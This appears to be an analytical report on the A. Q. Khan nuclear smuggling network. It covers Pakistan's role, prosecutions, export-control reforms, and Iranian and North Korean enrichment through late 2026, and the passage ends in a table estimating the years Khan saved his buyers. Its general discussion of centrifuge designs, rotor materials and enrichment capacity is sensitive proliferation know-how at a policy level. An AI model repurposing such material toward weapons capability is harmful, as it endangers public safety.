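Khan repeated a North Korean official's claim that Moscow gave North Korea 200 kg of plutonium in the mid-1950s. Jeffrey Lewis checked the claim in Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011) and calculated that this would have been about two-thirds of what the Soviet Union separated in 1955. Studies based on Soviet archives also contain no hint of such a gift. Lewis took Khan's statement as a sign that Khan would say almost anything to avoid blame, in this case by suggesting that North Korea already had the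 bomb.

Khan's best document is therefore the 1998 North Korean letter about the bribes, which he did not write. According to Rediff (2011), The Washington Post said that senior American and other Western officials had confirmed it was authentic. The two generals named in it called it a forgery, and Henderson, who passed it to the newspaper, said he lacked the resources to verify it, as DW's *Nuclear conspiracy* notes. Even if authentic, the letter is only a North Korean official's claim that the money reached the generals. Pakistan has not charged any officer.

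### A laboratory without supervision

In his thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, Christopher Clary (2005) concludes that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight", which agrees with Musharraf's claim that Khan had no orders. But Clary also faults how Pakistan ran its nuclear programme. He holds that the state made the trade possible because it had needed a bomb quickly and had given its laboratories the freedom to get one. A programme built on secret purchases abroad could not easily supervise its own buyers, and part of that purchasing operation became the export business.

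In a passage that Dawn quoted, Clary reasoned that the Pakistani state stood to gain too little from the trade to justify the risks. The obvious beneficiaries were Khan and the people who worked with him. This reasoning works well for Libya but less well for North Korea, because Pakistan's army got a missile from that relationship. One of Clary's advisers was Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who had worked on arms control for the body that manages the arsenal. That probably gave Clary unusual access, but it is also a reason to treat his conclusions with some caution.

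The International Institute for Strategic Studies reached a more mixed conclusion in its 2007 dossier on nuclear black markets. The dossier's editor, Fitzpatrick (2007), wrote in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* that the degree of state involvement varied and that the Libyan deal was almost wholly private.

The evidence suggests that the Pakistani state's involvement varied by customer. The case for it is weakest for Libya, whose order relied mostly on foreign workshops and largely arrived after Khan had lost his laboratory. With Iran, Beg's admission suggests that at least one army chief knew about a shipment and let it pass, but not that he ordered it. The case is strongest for North Korea, because the army wanted its missiles and military men travelled with Khan.

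Nobody has published an order from any Pakistani government to sell centrifuges. But Pakistan controls the records and most of the witnesses, so the lack of a document proves little. Musharraf wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan's wealth and corrupt practices had been common knowledge in Islamabad for years, and that governments had largely ignored them because his work was so important. By his account, the government had reason to investigate Khan and chose not to.

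### Was India the fourth customer?

No one has officially named the customer that the American and British agencies could not identify before 2003. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's investigation, told Pollack that members of the network used "the fourth customer" as a code. Inspectors also found records of centrifuge parts that did not match anything they had recovered. They considered several countries in the Middle East, and one lead in Syria turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory.

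Pollack, then a consultant to the US government, proposed India. His evidence includes the following:

- India's centrifuge closely resembles the German G-2, the design behind Pakistan's P-2. Apart from Pakistan, only Iran, North Korea and India were known to run machines of this type, and the first two were Khan's customers.
- Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa who supplied Khan, also sold equipment to India's centrifuge programme from the late 1980s.
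- Musharraf wrote of a "strong probability" that the Indian programme had its roots in the Dubai network.
- Khan gave his interrogators two contradictory explanations of how Pakistani technology could have reached India.

Pollack also thought the sale would have fit Khan's excuses for his other sales. Khan had told investigators that Iran and Libya could never master the technology and that North Korea already had plutonium. India also had plutonium weapons, and Khan thought little of its enrichment work.

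The case is weak where it infers Khan's involvement from that of his suppliers. Sinha, replying for an Indian research institute in *Playboy Magazine And AQ Khan*, argued that little public information exists about India's centrifuges and that a similar design does not prove who supplied it. She added that the South African charges against Wisser and his colleague Daniel Geiges concerned only Libya and Pakistan. South African court papers weaken that last objection. According to a report by Albright's institute, summarised by Dawn, they describe how a member of the network had flow meters for uranium gas made for India and sent an employee there to repair them.

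So at least one of Khan's suppliers sold to India. Wisser could have done that without Khan's knowledge, and he apparently had his own centrifuge designs to sell. Pollack's reading of Khan's character and shifting stories makes the theory more plausible but does not show that Khan was involved. The unmatched shipments are the main reason to think a fourth customer existed, but they do not point to India in particular.

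If Pollack is right, a Pakistani laboratory supplied India, Pakistan's enemy and another nuclear holdout. India would not necessarily have broken any commitment by buying, because it had not signed the NPT either.

### Arrests, trials and sentences

Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people in eight countries, none of them in Pakistan, who faced charges or had been through the courts by February 2007. The London institute's dossier identified about 40 people who had worked with Khan, and AFP reported that year that only a few were in prison. Later trials produced longer sentences, but courts suspended many of them.

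| Country | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan | Pardon in 2004; house arrest until a court lifted it in 2009 |
| Pakistan | Between 11 and 25 laboratory staff | Questioning, in most cases with some weeks in custody; no prosecutions |
| Malaysia | B. S. A. Tahir, Khan's chief lieutenant | Detention without trial from 2004 to 2008 |
| Switzerland | Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner | Plea bargain in 2012: 50 months, 41 months, and 24 months suspended; no return to prison |
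| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Five and a half years in 2008, less time already spent in custody; an earlier trial had collapsed |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser | 18 years suspended, with three years of house arrest, in 2007 |
| South Africa | Daniel Geiges | 13 years suspended, in 2008 |
| South Africa | Johan Meyer, whose firm built the gas equipment | No trial, in return for his evidence |
| Netherlands | Henk Slebos | One year, eight months of it suspended, in 2005, for exports to Pakistan |
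| Japan | Four executives of Mitutoyo, a maker of measuring machines | Guilty pleas in 2006; suspended sentences |
| Britain | The owners of a Dubai trading firm whom Tahir had accused | Investigation closed without charges |

The punishments were light partly because most suppliers had made or shipped a single component, and prosecutors had to prove that the suppliers knew its purpose. This was harder to prove because American officials were reluctant to share intelligence with the IAEA, which they thought prone to leaks, and because governments did little to help one another's investigations.

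In the Swiss case, Urs Tinner said he had tipped off American intelligence about the cargo on the BBC China. In 2007, before the Tinner family came to trial, the Swiss government ordered the destruction of files that police had seized from them, including designs for nuclear weapons. The government said it wanted to keep the designs from spreading further. The order also destroyed much of the evidence, including material that might have shown what the Tinners did for the CIA.

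In 2005 Pakistan agreed in principle to send centrifuges to the IAEA for testing, but still ruled out interviews with Khan and inspections of its nuclear facilities. Its foreign ministry said in May 2006 that it had investigated the matter thoroughly and shared the results.

Khan later took back his confession. He told an interviewer that the military had drafted it and that he had insisted on adding the words "in good faith". He died of complications from COVID-19 on 10 October 2021 (The Dispatch, *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan*, 2021).

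### Closing the gaps

The network had exploited several weaknesses in the rules, and governments tried to repair some of them while the investigations were still going on.

One gap was the lack of any standing arrangement for stopping suspect cargo. President Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, months before the BBC China's cargo was seized. States that join promise to search suspect ships in their own ports and waters, or under their own flag, and to consider letting other members board their ships. This gives them practised procedures and contacts, so they need not negotiate each interdiction from scratch. It gives them no new legal powers, and boarding a foreign ship on the high seas still generally requires the consent of the country whose flag it flies. Pakistan has not joined. The initiative would also have done little to stop Pakistani military aircraft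 flying to Pyongyang.

The more important gap was that the NPT does not bind private traffickers, who faced only the export laws that each country chose to have. The Malaysian police concluded that their country had no obligation even to inquire into exports of equipment that had only nuclear uses.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to outlaw the making, acquisition, transport or transfer of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by private persons. States must also control exports of related equipment and technology, guard sensitive materials and police their borders. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, these duties bind all UN members, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT. Those three states thus became legally obliged to stop private persons from passing nuclear weapons or related technology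 to others. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council that year, voted in favour.

Resolution 1540 has two limits that matter for a case like Khan's. It defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of a state, so if Pakistan's government did authorise the exchange with North Korea, the duty to punish traffickers would not have covered it. It also has no automatic penalty for a government that neglects its duties. A committee collects reports from states and arranges help for those that ask for it. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010, six years after the resolution.

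Pakistan passed its own export control law in September 2004. The older rules exempted the Ministry of Defence and let an official of the Export Promotion Bureau waive them for any enterprise, apparently without an audit, according to NTI's *aq khan revelations*. The new law covers technology and technical assistance as well as goods, and applies to Pakistanis abroad and to people working for the state. Offenders face up to 14 years in prison and the loss of their property. On paper, the law forbids almost everything Khan did, but only Pakistan enforces it, and the sites the centrifuges came from remain closed to inspectors.

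The Arms Control Association doubted at the time that such measures could prevent another Khan affair. Export controls are meant to delay a buyer long enough for diplomacy to work, but a supplier who can sell everything removes that delay. The association wanted Washington to make its aid conditional on full access to Khan and better controls.

The new rules also did little about Pakistan's own purchases. Fitzpatrick told reporters in 2007 that the programme still relied partly on illicit supplies. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* describes a Pakistani purchasing network that had handled large volumes of goods with civil and military uses since at least 2014, and lists Khan's old laboratory among its customers.

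### Living with the holdouts

The United States was slow to let Khan's sales affect its relations with Pakistan. In March 2004, six weeks after Khan's confession, Powell announced that Pakistan would become a "major non-NATO ally", which made military cooperation easier. The Bush administration had already proposed $3 billion in aid over five years. For the following year it asked Congress for about $700 million for Pakistan, and just $1 million to help improve its export controls.

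India received something that Pakistan wanted more than aid. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had refused to sell reactors and fuel to any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless it put all its nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards. In September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the group exempted India. In return, India undertook to:

- separate its civil plants from its military ones and put the civil ones under safeguards, including 14 of its 22 power reactors
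- accept the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement for those plants
- continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests
- bring its export controls into line with the group's rules
- refrain from passing enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it.

The last promise resembles the one Zia gave Reagan, but India made it publicly, and all the supplier countries knew of it when they decided. India kept its weapons, its military plants stayed closed to inspectors, and it did not have to stop producing material for bombs. American law provided for ending the cooperation if India tested a weapon, while the group's decision relied on India's voluntary halt to testing.

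The exemption rested largely on India's reputation for not helping other countries to get the bomb. Arms Control Wonk (2012) noted that Pollack's theory could therefore have mattered to countries such as Japan and Australia if they had believed it, even though Pollack accused India only of buying.

Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India. Bush refused in Islamabad in March 2006, saying that the two countries had "different needs and different histories". Khan was one reason, but Washington also wanted India as a partner against China. The refusal was still a lasting penalty for Pakistan's record. China reduced that penalty by continuing to supply reactors. It said that an agreement made before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 covered the sales, but other members disputed this.

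The IAEA has since given Pakistan a limited endorsement. From 28 September to 9 October 2026, at the government's request, a seven-member team carried out the agency's first physical-protection review there, comparing the country's defences against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access with international practice. The team examined laws and regulations and visited one site, the Karachi reactor that ran from 1971 to 2021 and is now being dismantled. According to Business Standard's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* (2026), it found the national system "robust" and "appropriately implemented at the facility visited". The team also recommended improvements, but ABC Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026) reports that the agency did not publish them.

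The team did not inspect Pakistan's weapons facilities, as NDTV pointed out. It was hosted by the national nuclear regulator, which oversees civilian installations, so its finding does not directly cover Kahuta, where Khan's centrifuges came from. The team also did not review export controls or investigate past sales. Guards and fences protect uranium from unauthorized people, but Khan ran the laboratory and could send its equipment out on official aircraft.

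## After 2004: what Iran and North Korea built

Libya paid the Khan network more cash than any other known customer and got the least from it. Nearly everything in its enrichment programme came from the network, but by its own account it never fed uranium into a cascade, and it had too few experienced engineers to make up for what the sellers failed to deliver. Iran and North Korea had bought less, but their engineers learned to make centrifuges themselves, so both could carry on after the network collapsed.

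### Iran's copy of the P-1

An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors who visited the following February found a pilot plant designed for about 1,000 centrifuges and underground halls meant for more than 50,000.

Iran's centrifuge was the P-1, which it renamed the IR-1. Iran kept the P-1's aluminium rotor, made of four tubes joined by flexible steel rings called bellows. It linked the first machines in cascades of 164, close to the 168 in one of the network's drawings. By 2003 Iranian workshops, many of them belonging to military industries, were making most of the parts.

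The uranium gas came by a different route. China sold Iran a tonne of it in 1991, and Iran used a little in its first centrifuge tests. The plant at Isfahan that later made Iran's gas follows a Chinese design, but China pulled out of the project in 1997 under American pressure and Iranian engineers finished the plant themselves.

Iran tested a ten-machine cascade with uranium gas in August 2003. It then suspended enrichment, with interruptions, while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and resumed in early 2006. That April, nineteen years after it bought the drawings, it announced that a cascade of 164 IR-1s had enriched uranium to about 3.5 per cent, the level used in ordinary reactor fuel.

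Growth after that was much faster. The table gives the IAEA's counts, except for 2016, where it gives the limits set by the 2015 nuclear deal.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 164 IR-1s in the first full cascade | About 3.5% |
| November 2007 | Nearly 3,000 IR-1s | Below 5% |
| November 2013 | About 19,000, of which about 1,000 were IR-2ms | Just under 20% |
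| January 2016 | 6,104 IR-1s, with 5,060 allowed to enrich | 3.67% |
| June 2025 | Over 20,000 IR-1s, IR-2ms, IR-4s and IR-6s | 60% |
| December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Iran needed so many IR-1s partly because the machine was poor. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 to 6,000 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment, depending on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. An IR-1 in a working cascade produced less than one SWU a year, so making the material for one bomb in a year would have taken more than 5,000 machines. IR-1s also broke down often. Iran removed about 1,000 of them around the end of 2009, probably because of Stuxnet, a computer program that interfered with their motor speeds. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

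### Machines that Khan did not sell

Iran had had drawings of the better P-2 since 1996 but could not make its rotor from maraging steel. The Iranian contractor who began work on the design in 2002 told the IAEA that he had tried carbon fibre instead. Iran later did the same in the IR-2m, which it began installing in large numbers at Natanz in 2013. The IR-2m follows the P-2's general layout, but its rotor tubes are carbon fibre and only the bellows are maraging steel. In the IR-4 the bellows are carbon fibre too. Iran thus avoided the step at which the South African firm making rotors for Libya had failed.

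An IR-2m has roughly four or five times the enrichment capacity of an IR-1. Iran still needed imports to build these machines, above all high-strength carbon fibre and special steel, but it bought them through its own front companies after Khan's network had gone.

The fast IR-6 centrifuge has no known counterpart among the machines the network sold. By 2025 Iran was using it to replace the IR-1, the Khan-era design. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records a letter of 12 June that year in which Iran said it would replace the IR-1s in six cascades at Fordow, its plant inside a mountain near Qom, with IR-6s.

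The network was directly responsible for the IR-1. It shares responsibility for the IR-2m and IR-4 with Iranian engineers and later foreign suppliers. The IR-6 is mostly Iranian work, although its developers came from a programme whose engineers had spent years learning on the P-1.

### The 2015 deal and enrichment to 60 per cent

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its programme in return for relief from sanctions. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas. It also put about 13,000 centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring and shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. American officials estimated that Iran would need a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The deal did not require Iran to destroy most of its machines and let it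 keep testing advanced models in small numbers.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. Exactly a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step, and by 23 February 2021 it had stopped carrying them out altogether. The IAEA then lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran was making, and the agency says it can never recover that information.

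Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 60 per cent at the Natanz pilot plant on 17 April 2021, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). The institute, Albright's research group, put the stock at 10 kg by the end of that August and estimated that about 40 kg would be enough for one bomb. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, enough for eleven bombs by that measure.

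At 60 per cent enrichment, uranium has only two unwanted atoms for every three useful ones, so very little further enrichment work is needed to reach weapons grade. Iran's advanced machines did the last stage of enrichment, but their feed came mainly from the large Natanz plant, which enriched only to 5 per cent, mostly with IR-1s and IR-2ms. The centrifuges that Iran derived from Khan's designs therefore still did much of the total work.

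Iran had not built a weapon, and it denied wanting one. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on bomb-related technology before the end of 2003, and it found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but canceled when Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites, and the attacks ended on 24 June.

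The IAEA judged from satellite pictures that Fordow had probably suffered very significant damage and that bombs had extensively damaged both plants at Natanz. The strikes also hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran made centrifuge parts. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that Albright's institute concluded the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 machines and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output at those plants.

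That conclusion covers only the known plants, not the fourth plant, any centrifuges that Iran made and stored after monitoring lapsed in 2021, or the enriched uranium. On the day the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. But on 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's enriched uranium and its compliance with UN demands, which had come back into force that autumn. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

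Inspectors regained some access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, records that Iran had let them into every undamaged nuclear facility at least once, apart from a power station in the early stages of construction, but into none of the bombed sites. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency did not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant was.

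### The 2026 war and Pakistan's mediation

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, advising on verification. Technical talks were due in Vienna in the week of 2 March, but the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at targets across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes.

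A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April and the parties later extended it indefinitely, according to Dunya News' *US-Iran peace deal*. Pakistan then hosted the first face-to-face talks between the United States and Iran in 47 years and brokered a memorandum, which the two countries signed in June. The memorandum set out a path towards reopening the strait and negotiating over the nuclear programme.

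Each side soon accused the other of breaking the agreement, and by late July they were fighting again. Pakistan Today's *US and Iran hold fire as talks gather pace* (2026) describes the second day of a pause in strikes, as Pakistan and Qatar carried messages between the two sides. The mediators were still doing so at the end of November. Arab News' *Pakistan’s PM and Iranian president meet in Tehran* reports that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, who was in Tehran on 4 December for a regional economic meeting, urged restraint and diplomacy when he met Iran's president. An American naval blockade of Iranian ports was still in place.

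Pakistan has been mediating over a nuclear programme that began with centrifuge drawings from its own laboratory. Its usefulness as a mediator probably comes more from its working relations with both governments than from that history, which reports of the talks hardly mention.

### What is known about Iran in December 2026

On 13 November the IAEA sent its members a confidential report on Iran. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi's finding that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material from peaceful uses. Inspectors could not verify the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and they also did not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was.

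Neither finding shows that Iran has moved material into a weapons programme. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock remained near the Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. But by November inspectors had been unable to verify the stock for 17 months, and the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month.

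The IAEA also told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the fourth plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency could not say whether the plant held any uranium or had ever operated. The only inspection that press accounts describe since the war began is a September visit to the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel and is unrelated to Khan's centrifuges.

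Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, reports that Iran is refusing wider access and will not discuss resuming inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Grossi had already rejected this argument in February, writing that a country's safeguards duties cannot depend on the removal of threats. Iran's fear of attack is well founded, since attacks in both wars hit plants that had been under inspection. But the outside world now has less information about the uranium than it had before the bombing.

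In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the NPT. On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman said that no decision to withdraw had reached the ministry and that Iran remained a party, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. As of late November there were no reports that Iran had given formal notice, which would start the treaty's three-month withdrawal period. Iran was therefore still bound by the treaty, but the IAEA could not check whether it was meeting its most important obligations.

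### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea did not need Khan for its first bombs. It built a small reactor at Yongbyon, using a type of design that Britain had made public decades earlier, and started it in 1986. A nearby plant separates plutonium from the spent fuel. North Korea tested its first weapon in October 2006, and outside experts generally agree that it was a plutonium device.

Khan's sales affected the plutonium programme indirectly, however. A 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen the reactor. Other disputes had already weakened the agreement by October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of running a secret centrifuge enrichment programme. That dispute ended the agreement within months, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and left the NPT.

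The reactor still yields little plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the 2025 campaign to reprocess its fuel produced 4 to 6 kg, about one bomb's worth. A larger reactor at Yongbyon has been running since April 2026 and could add to this supply if North Korea reprocesses its fuel.

### North Korea's uranium plants

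North Korea had long denied enriching uranium, but in November 2010 it showed a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. His hosts told him that construction had begun in April 2009 and that the hall held 2,000 machines with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. That is 4 SWU a year per machine, about what a P-2 can do and far beyond a P-1.

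The North Korean hosts said that they had made everything at home and modelled the machines on those at Almelo in the Netherlands and Rokkasho in Japan. Khan had visited the Almelo plant in 1972 while working in the Netherlands. Musharraf wrote in his memoir that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, so the Khan network is a much more likely source of the design than either plant.

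The network could not have supplied 2,000 finished machines. North Korea bought materials abroad, including the aluminium tubes that German authorities stopped in 2003, and built the machines itself. Hecker thought the hall had been built too quickly to be the country's first, and suspected that North Korean engineers had practised elsewhere. North Korea took about 13 years to go from Khan's first suspected deliveries to 2,000 centrifuges, while Iran took 20 years from its purchase to reach nearly 3,000. One likely reason for the difference is that North Korea already had nuclear engineers with long experience of reactors and reprocessing, although it also seems to have received the better P-2 centrifuge from the start.

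IAEA inspectors have not been in North Korea since 2009, so the agency works from satellite images and North Korean photographs. In June 2025 Grossi said that a new building at Yongbyon was similar in size and features to the known enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, according to Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. By March 2026 he had added that its power supply and cooling also matched. In June North Korea published pictures of its leader, Kim Jong Un, visiting a new enrichment plant, but did not say where it was.

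The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that the IAEA identified the plant as the Yongbyon building by comparing these pictures with satellite images taken during its construction. The agency estimated that the building has room for up to 28 cascades and found signs that an annex at Kangson began operating in January 2026. Work on another extension, to the hall that Hecker saw, began in mid-September, and the exterior was complete by late October. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) adds a suspected site at Kusong. In 2025, before Kim showed off the new plant, South Korea's unification minister said that four plants were running, so outsiders may not have publicly identified every site.

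VERTIC, a London group that studies how to verify treaties, estimates that the Yongbyon and Kangson plants together can now do about 90,900 SWU of work a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's estimate that this could produce about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium. At 25 kg a bomb, that is enough for 15 bombs a year, over ten times what the plutonium from the latest reprocessing campaign could supply. If the centrifuges perform as Hecker's hosts claimed theirs did, that capacity would require nearly 23,000 of them, slightly more than Iran had before the 2025 strikes. All of this assumes that the plants are full and running continuously, which nobody outside the country can confirm.

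The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* cites a March 2026 estimate by the Federation of American Scientists that North Korea has about 60 warheads. North Korea has not revealed how many of them use uranium. Its plutonium reactor is too small to have supplied that many warheads unless each uses very little plutonium, so a large share probably depend on enriched uranium.

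## How much of the harm came from tolerating Pakistan

Iran and North Korea both enrich uranium with centrifuges derived from Khan's, and Iran's enrichment has been the stated reason for two rounds of bombing. These harms can be attributed to American tolerance of Pakistan only if Khan gave the buyers something they would not soon have had anyway, his trade depended on Pakistan's position outside the NPT, and the United States had another policy available that would have prevented or reduced the sales. Defenders of 1980s policy can dispute any of these conditions.

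### What the buyers could have done alone

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, has made the best case that the buyers did not need Khan. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s is "within reach of nearly all states", without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He relied on the history of centrifuge work in about twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. He told MIT News, in a *3 Questions* interview, that his research had included talks with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technological barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

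Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts the count at 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities, and adds that several of the others could have managed alone. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run off one diesel generator. It would have cost perhaps $20 million in 2014.

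The centrifuge Kemp has in mind is simpler than any Khan sold. A spinning rotor vibrates violently at certain speeds. A "subcritical" centrifuge is short and stays below the first of those speeds, while a "supercritical" one is longer and must pass through at least one of them without breaking. The P-1, with its four tubes joined by bellows, is supercritical. Kemp estimated that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, whereas countries that developed their own subcritical machines took two years on average. The main technical report on the subcritical type, by the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, has been public since 1960. Australia began its programme in the 1960s with two engineers.

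Simple centrifuges have low output. Zippe's produced about 0.4 SWU a year and a somewhat longer German version about 1, so making the material for one bomb a year would take roughly 5,000 to 14,000 of them. But Iran's copy of the P-1 also produced less than 1 SWU a year. Although the P-1, Khan's first product, was more complex, it gave Iran little or no more output than a good subcritical machine would have.

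Kemp's history has a weakness as a guide to Iran or Libya, because he studied countries that had centrifuge programmes, and countries that couldn't build centrifuges are less likely to have tried. Italy and Sweden, which the MIT interview names among the independent developers, had far stronger engineering industries than Iran had in 1987. The two-year average also covers only the time to a working design, and building a plant with thousands of machines takes much more work. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early study by the contractor Union Carbide, which concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to build it quickly.

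Kemp accepts some limits to his argument. He told MIT News that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed because of their own institutions. He also thinks export controls slow countries down and keep them from getting the better centrifuges.

### Whether Khan could sell skill

In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argued that the network's buyers had too little tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes two sociologists who define it as knowledge that nobody can effectively pass on "by entirely impersonal means". By that definition, drawings and crates of parts could not effectively convey it on their own. Montgomery's technical review concluded that Iran, North Korea and Libya had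 been "unable to significantly cut development times".

Twenty years later, Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) went further and argued that the centrifuge technology Khan spread slowed the programmes that received it. By his account, Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain the choice of materials and tolerances. Pakistani engineers had been working on a simpler subcritical machine, and switching to Khan's design forced them to change all their enrichment plans. Iran and Libya then received the same difficult design along with worn parts, and had nobody to check the parts' quality.

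Montgomery's other mechanism is that buying from the network exposed its customers. Since they all used the same parts, intelligence agencies could learn from one order what to look for in the next. The aluminium tubes that North Korea ordered had telltale dimensions, and knowledge of the machines helped the people who sabotaged Iran's plant with Stuxnet. The network's collapse exposed the customers as well as Pakistan.

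Whether Khan's help made things worse depends on what the buyers would have done without it. Montgomery himself observes that the states seeking help are often those least able to use it. Without Khan, such a state might have chosen a simple centrifuge and built it in two years, or it might have got nowhere. Exposure also helps only if somebody acts on it in time. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya but did not act against the network until 2003, and Germany intercepted tubes bound for North Korea without ending the programme there.

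Iran's record partly supports both scholars. Iran took twelve years to get from drawings to a centrifuge running on uranium gas, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Khan sold a shortcut. But it had few people working on the project until 1997, and its first test with gas came about two years after it added staff. That is close to Kemp's average for a country working alone on a design easier than the P-1, so the P-1 doesn't seem to have slowed Iran down at that stage. Iran had drawings to work from and could ask the sellers questions, although the parts they supplied were often bad.

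Libya tried both routes and failed. Its foreign expert worked for about a decade without producing a working centrifuge, and the boxes from the network were still unopened when inspectors came. Kemp's point about institutions explains these failures better than anything about the machines.

North Korea is the hardest case for Montgomery. He concedes that it chose the better P-2 design and quickly learned to make the parts at home. He correctly notes that its first test used plutonium, so Khan did not bring forward its first bomb. But the first test is the wrong measure for a country that now depends on enriched uranium for most of its growth in warheads. Reaching the enrichment capacity that VERTIC estimates would take nearly 23,000 centrifuges of the quality that Hecker's hosts described, or about 91,000 to 211,000 simple ones. Kemp's argument that anyone can build a basic centrifuge is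 much less reassuring at that scale.

### An estimate of the years saved

Nobody can observe how Iran, Libya or North Korea would have fared without Khan. The figures below are the author's estimates and rest on the author's own assumptions, including that no other seller would have taken Khan's place and that the buyers would have wanted enrichment just as much.

| Buyer and milestone | Low estimate | Assumption behind it | High estimate | Assumption behind it |
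|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: first centrifuge run on uranium gas, 1999 | 0 years | Iran would have begun serious work in 1997, as it did, and needed Kemp's average of two years for a simple machine | 8 years | Iran would have begun in 1997 but needed ten years, the length of Libya's failed attempt with a foreign expert |
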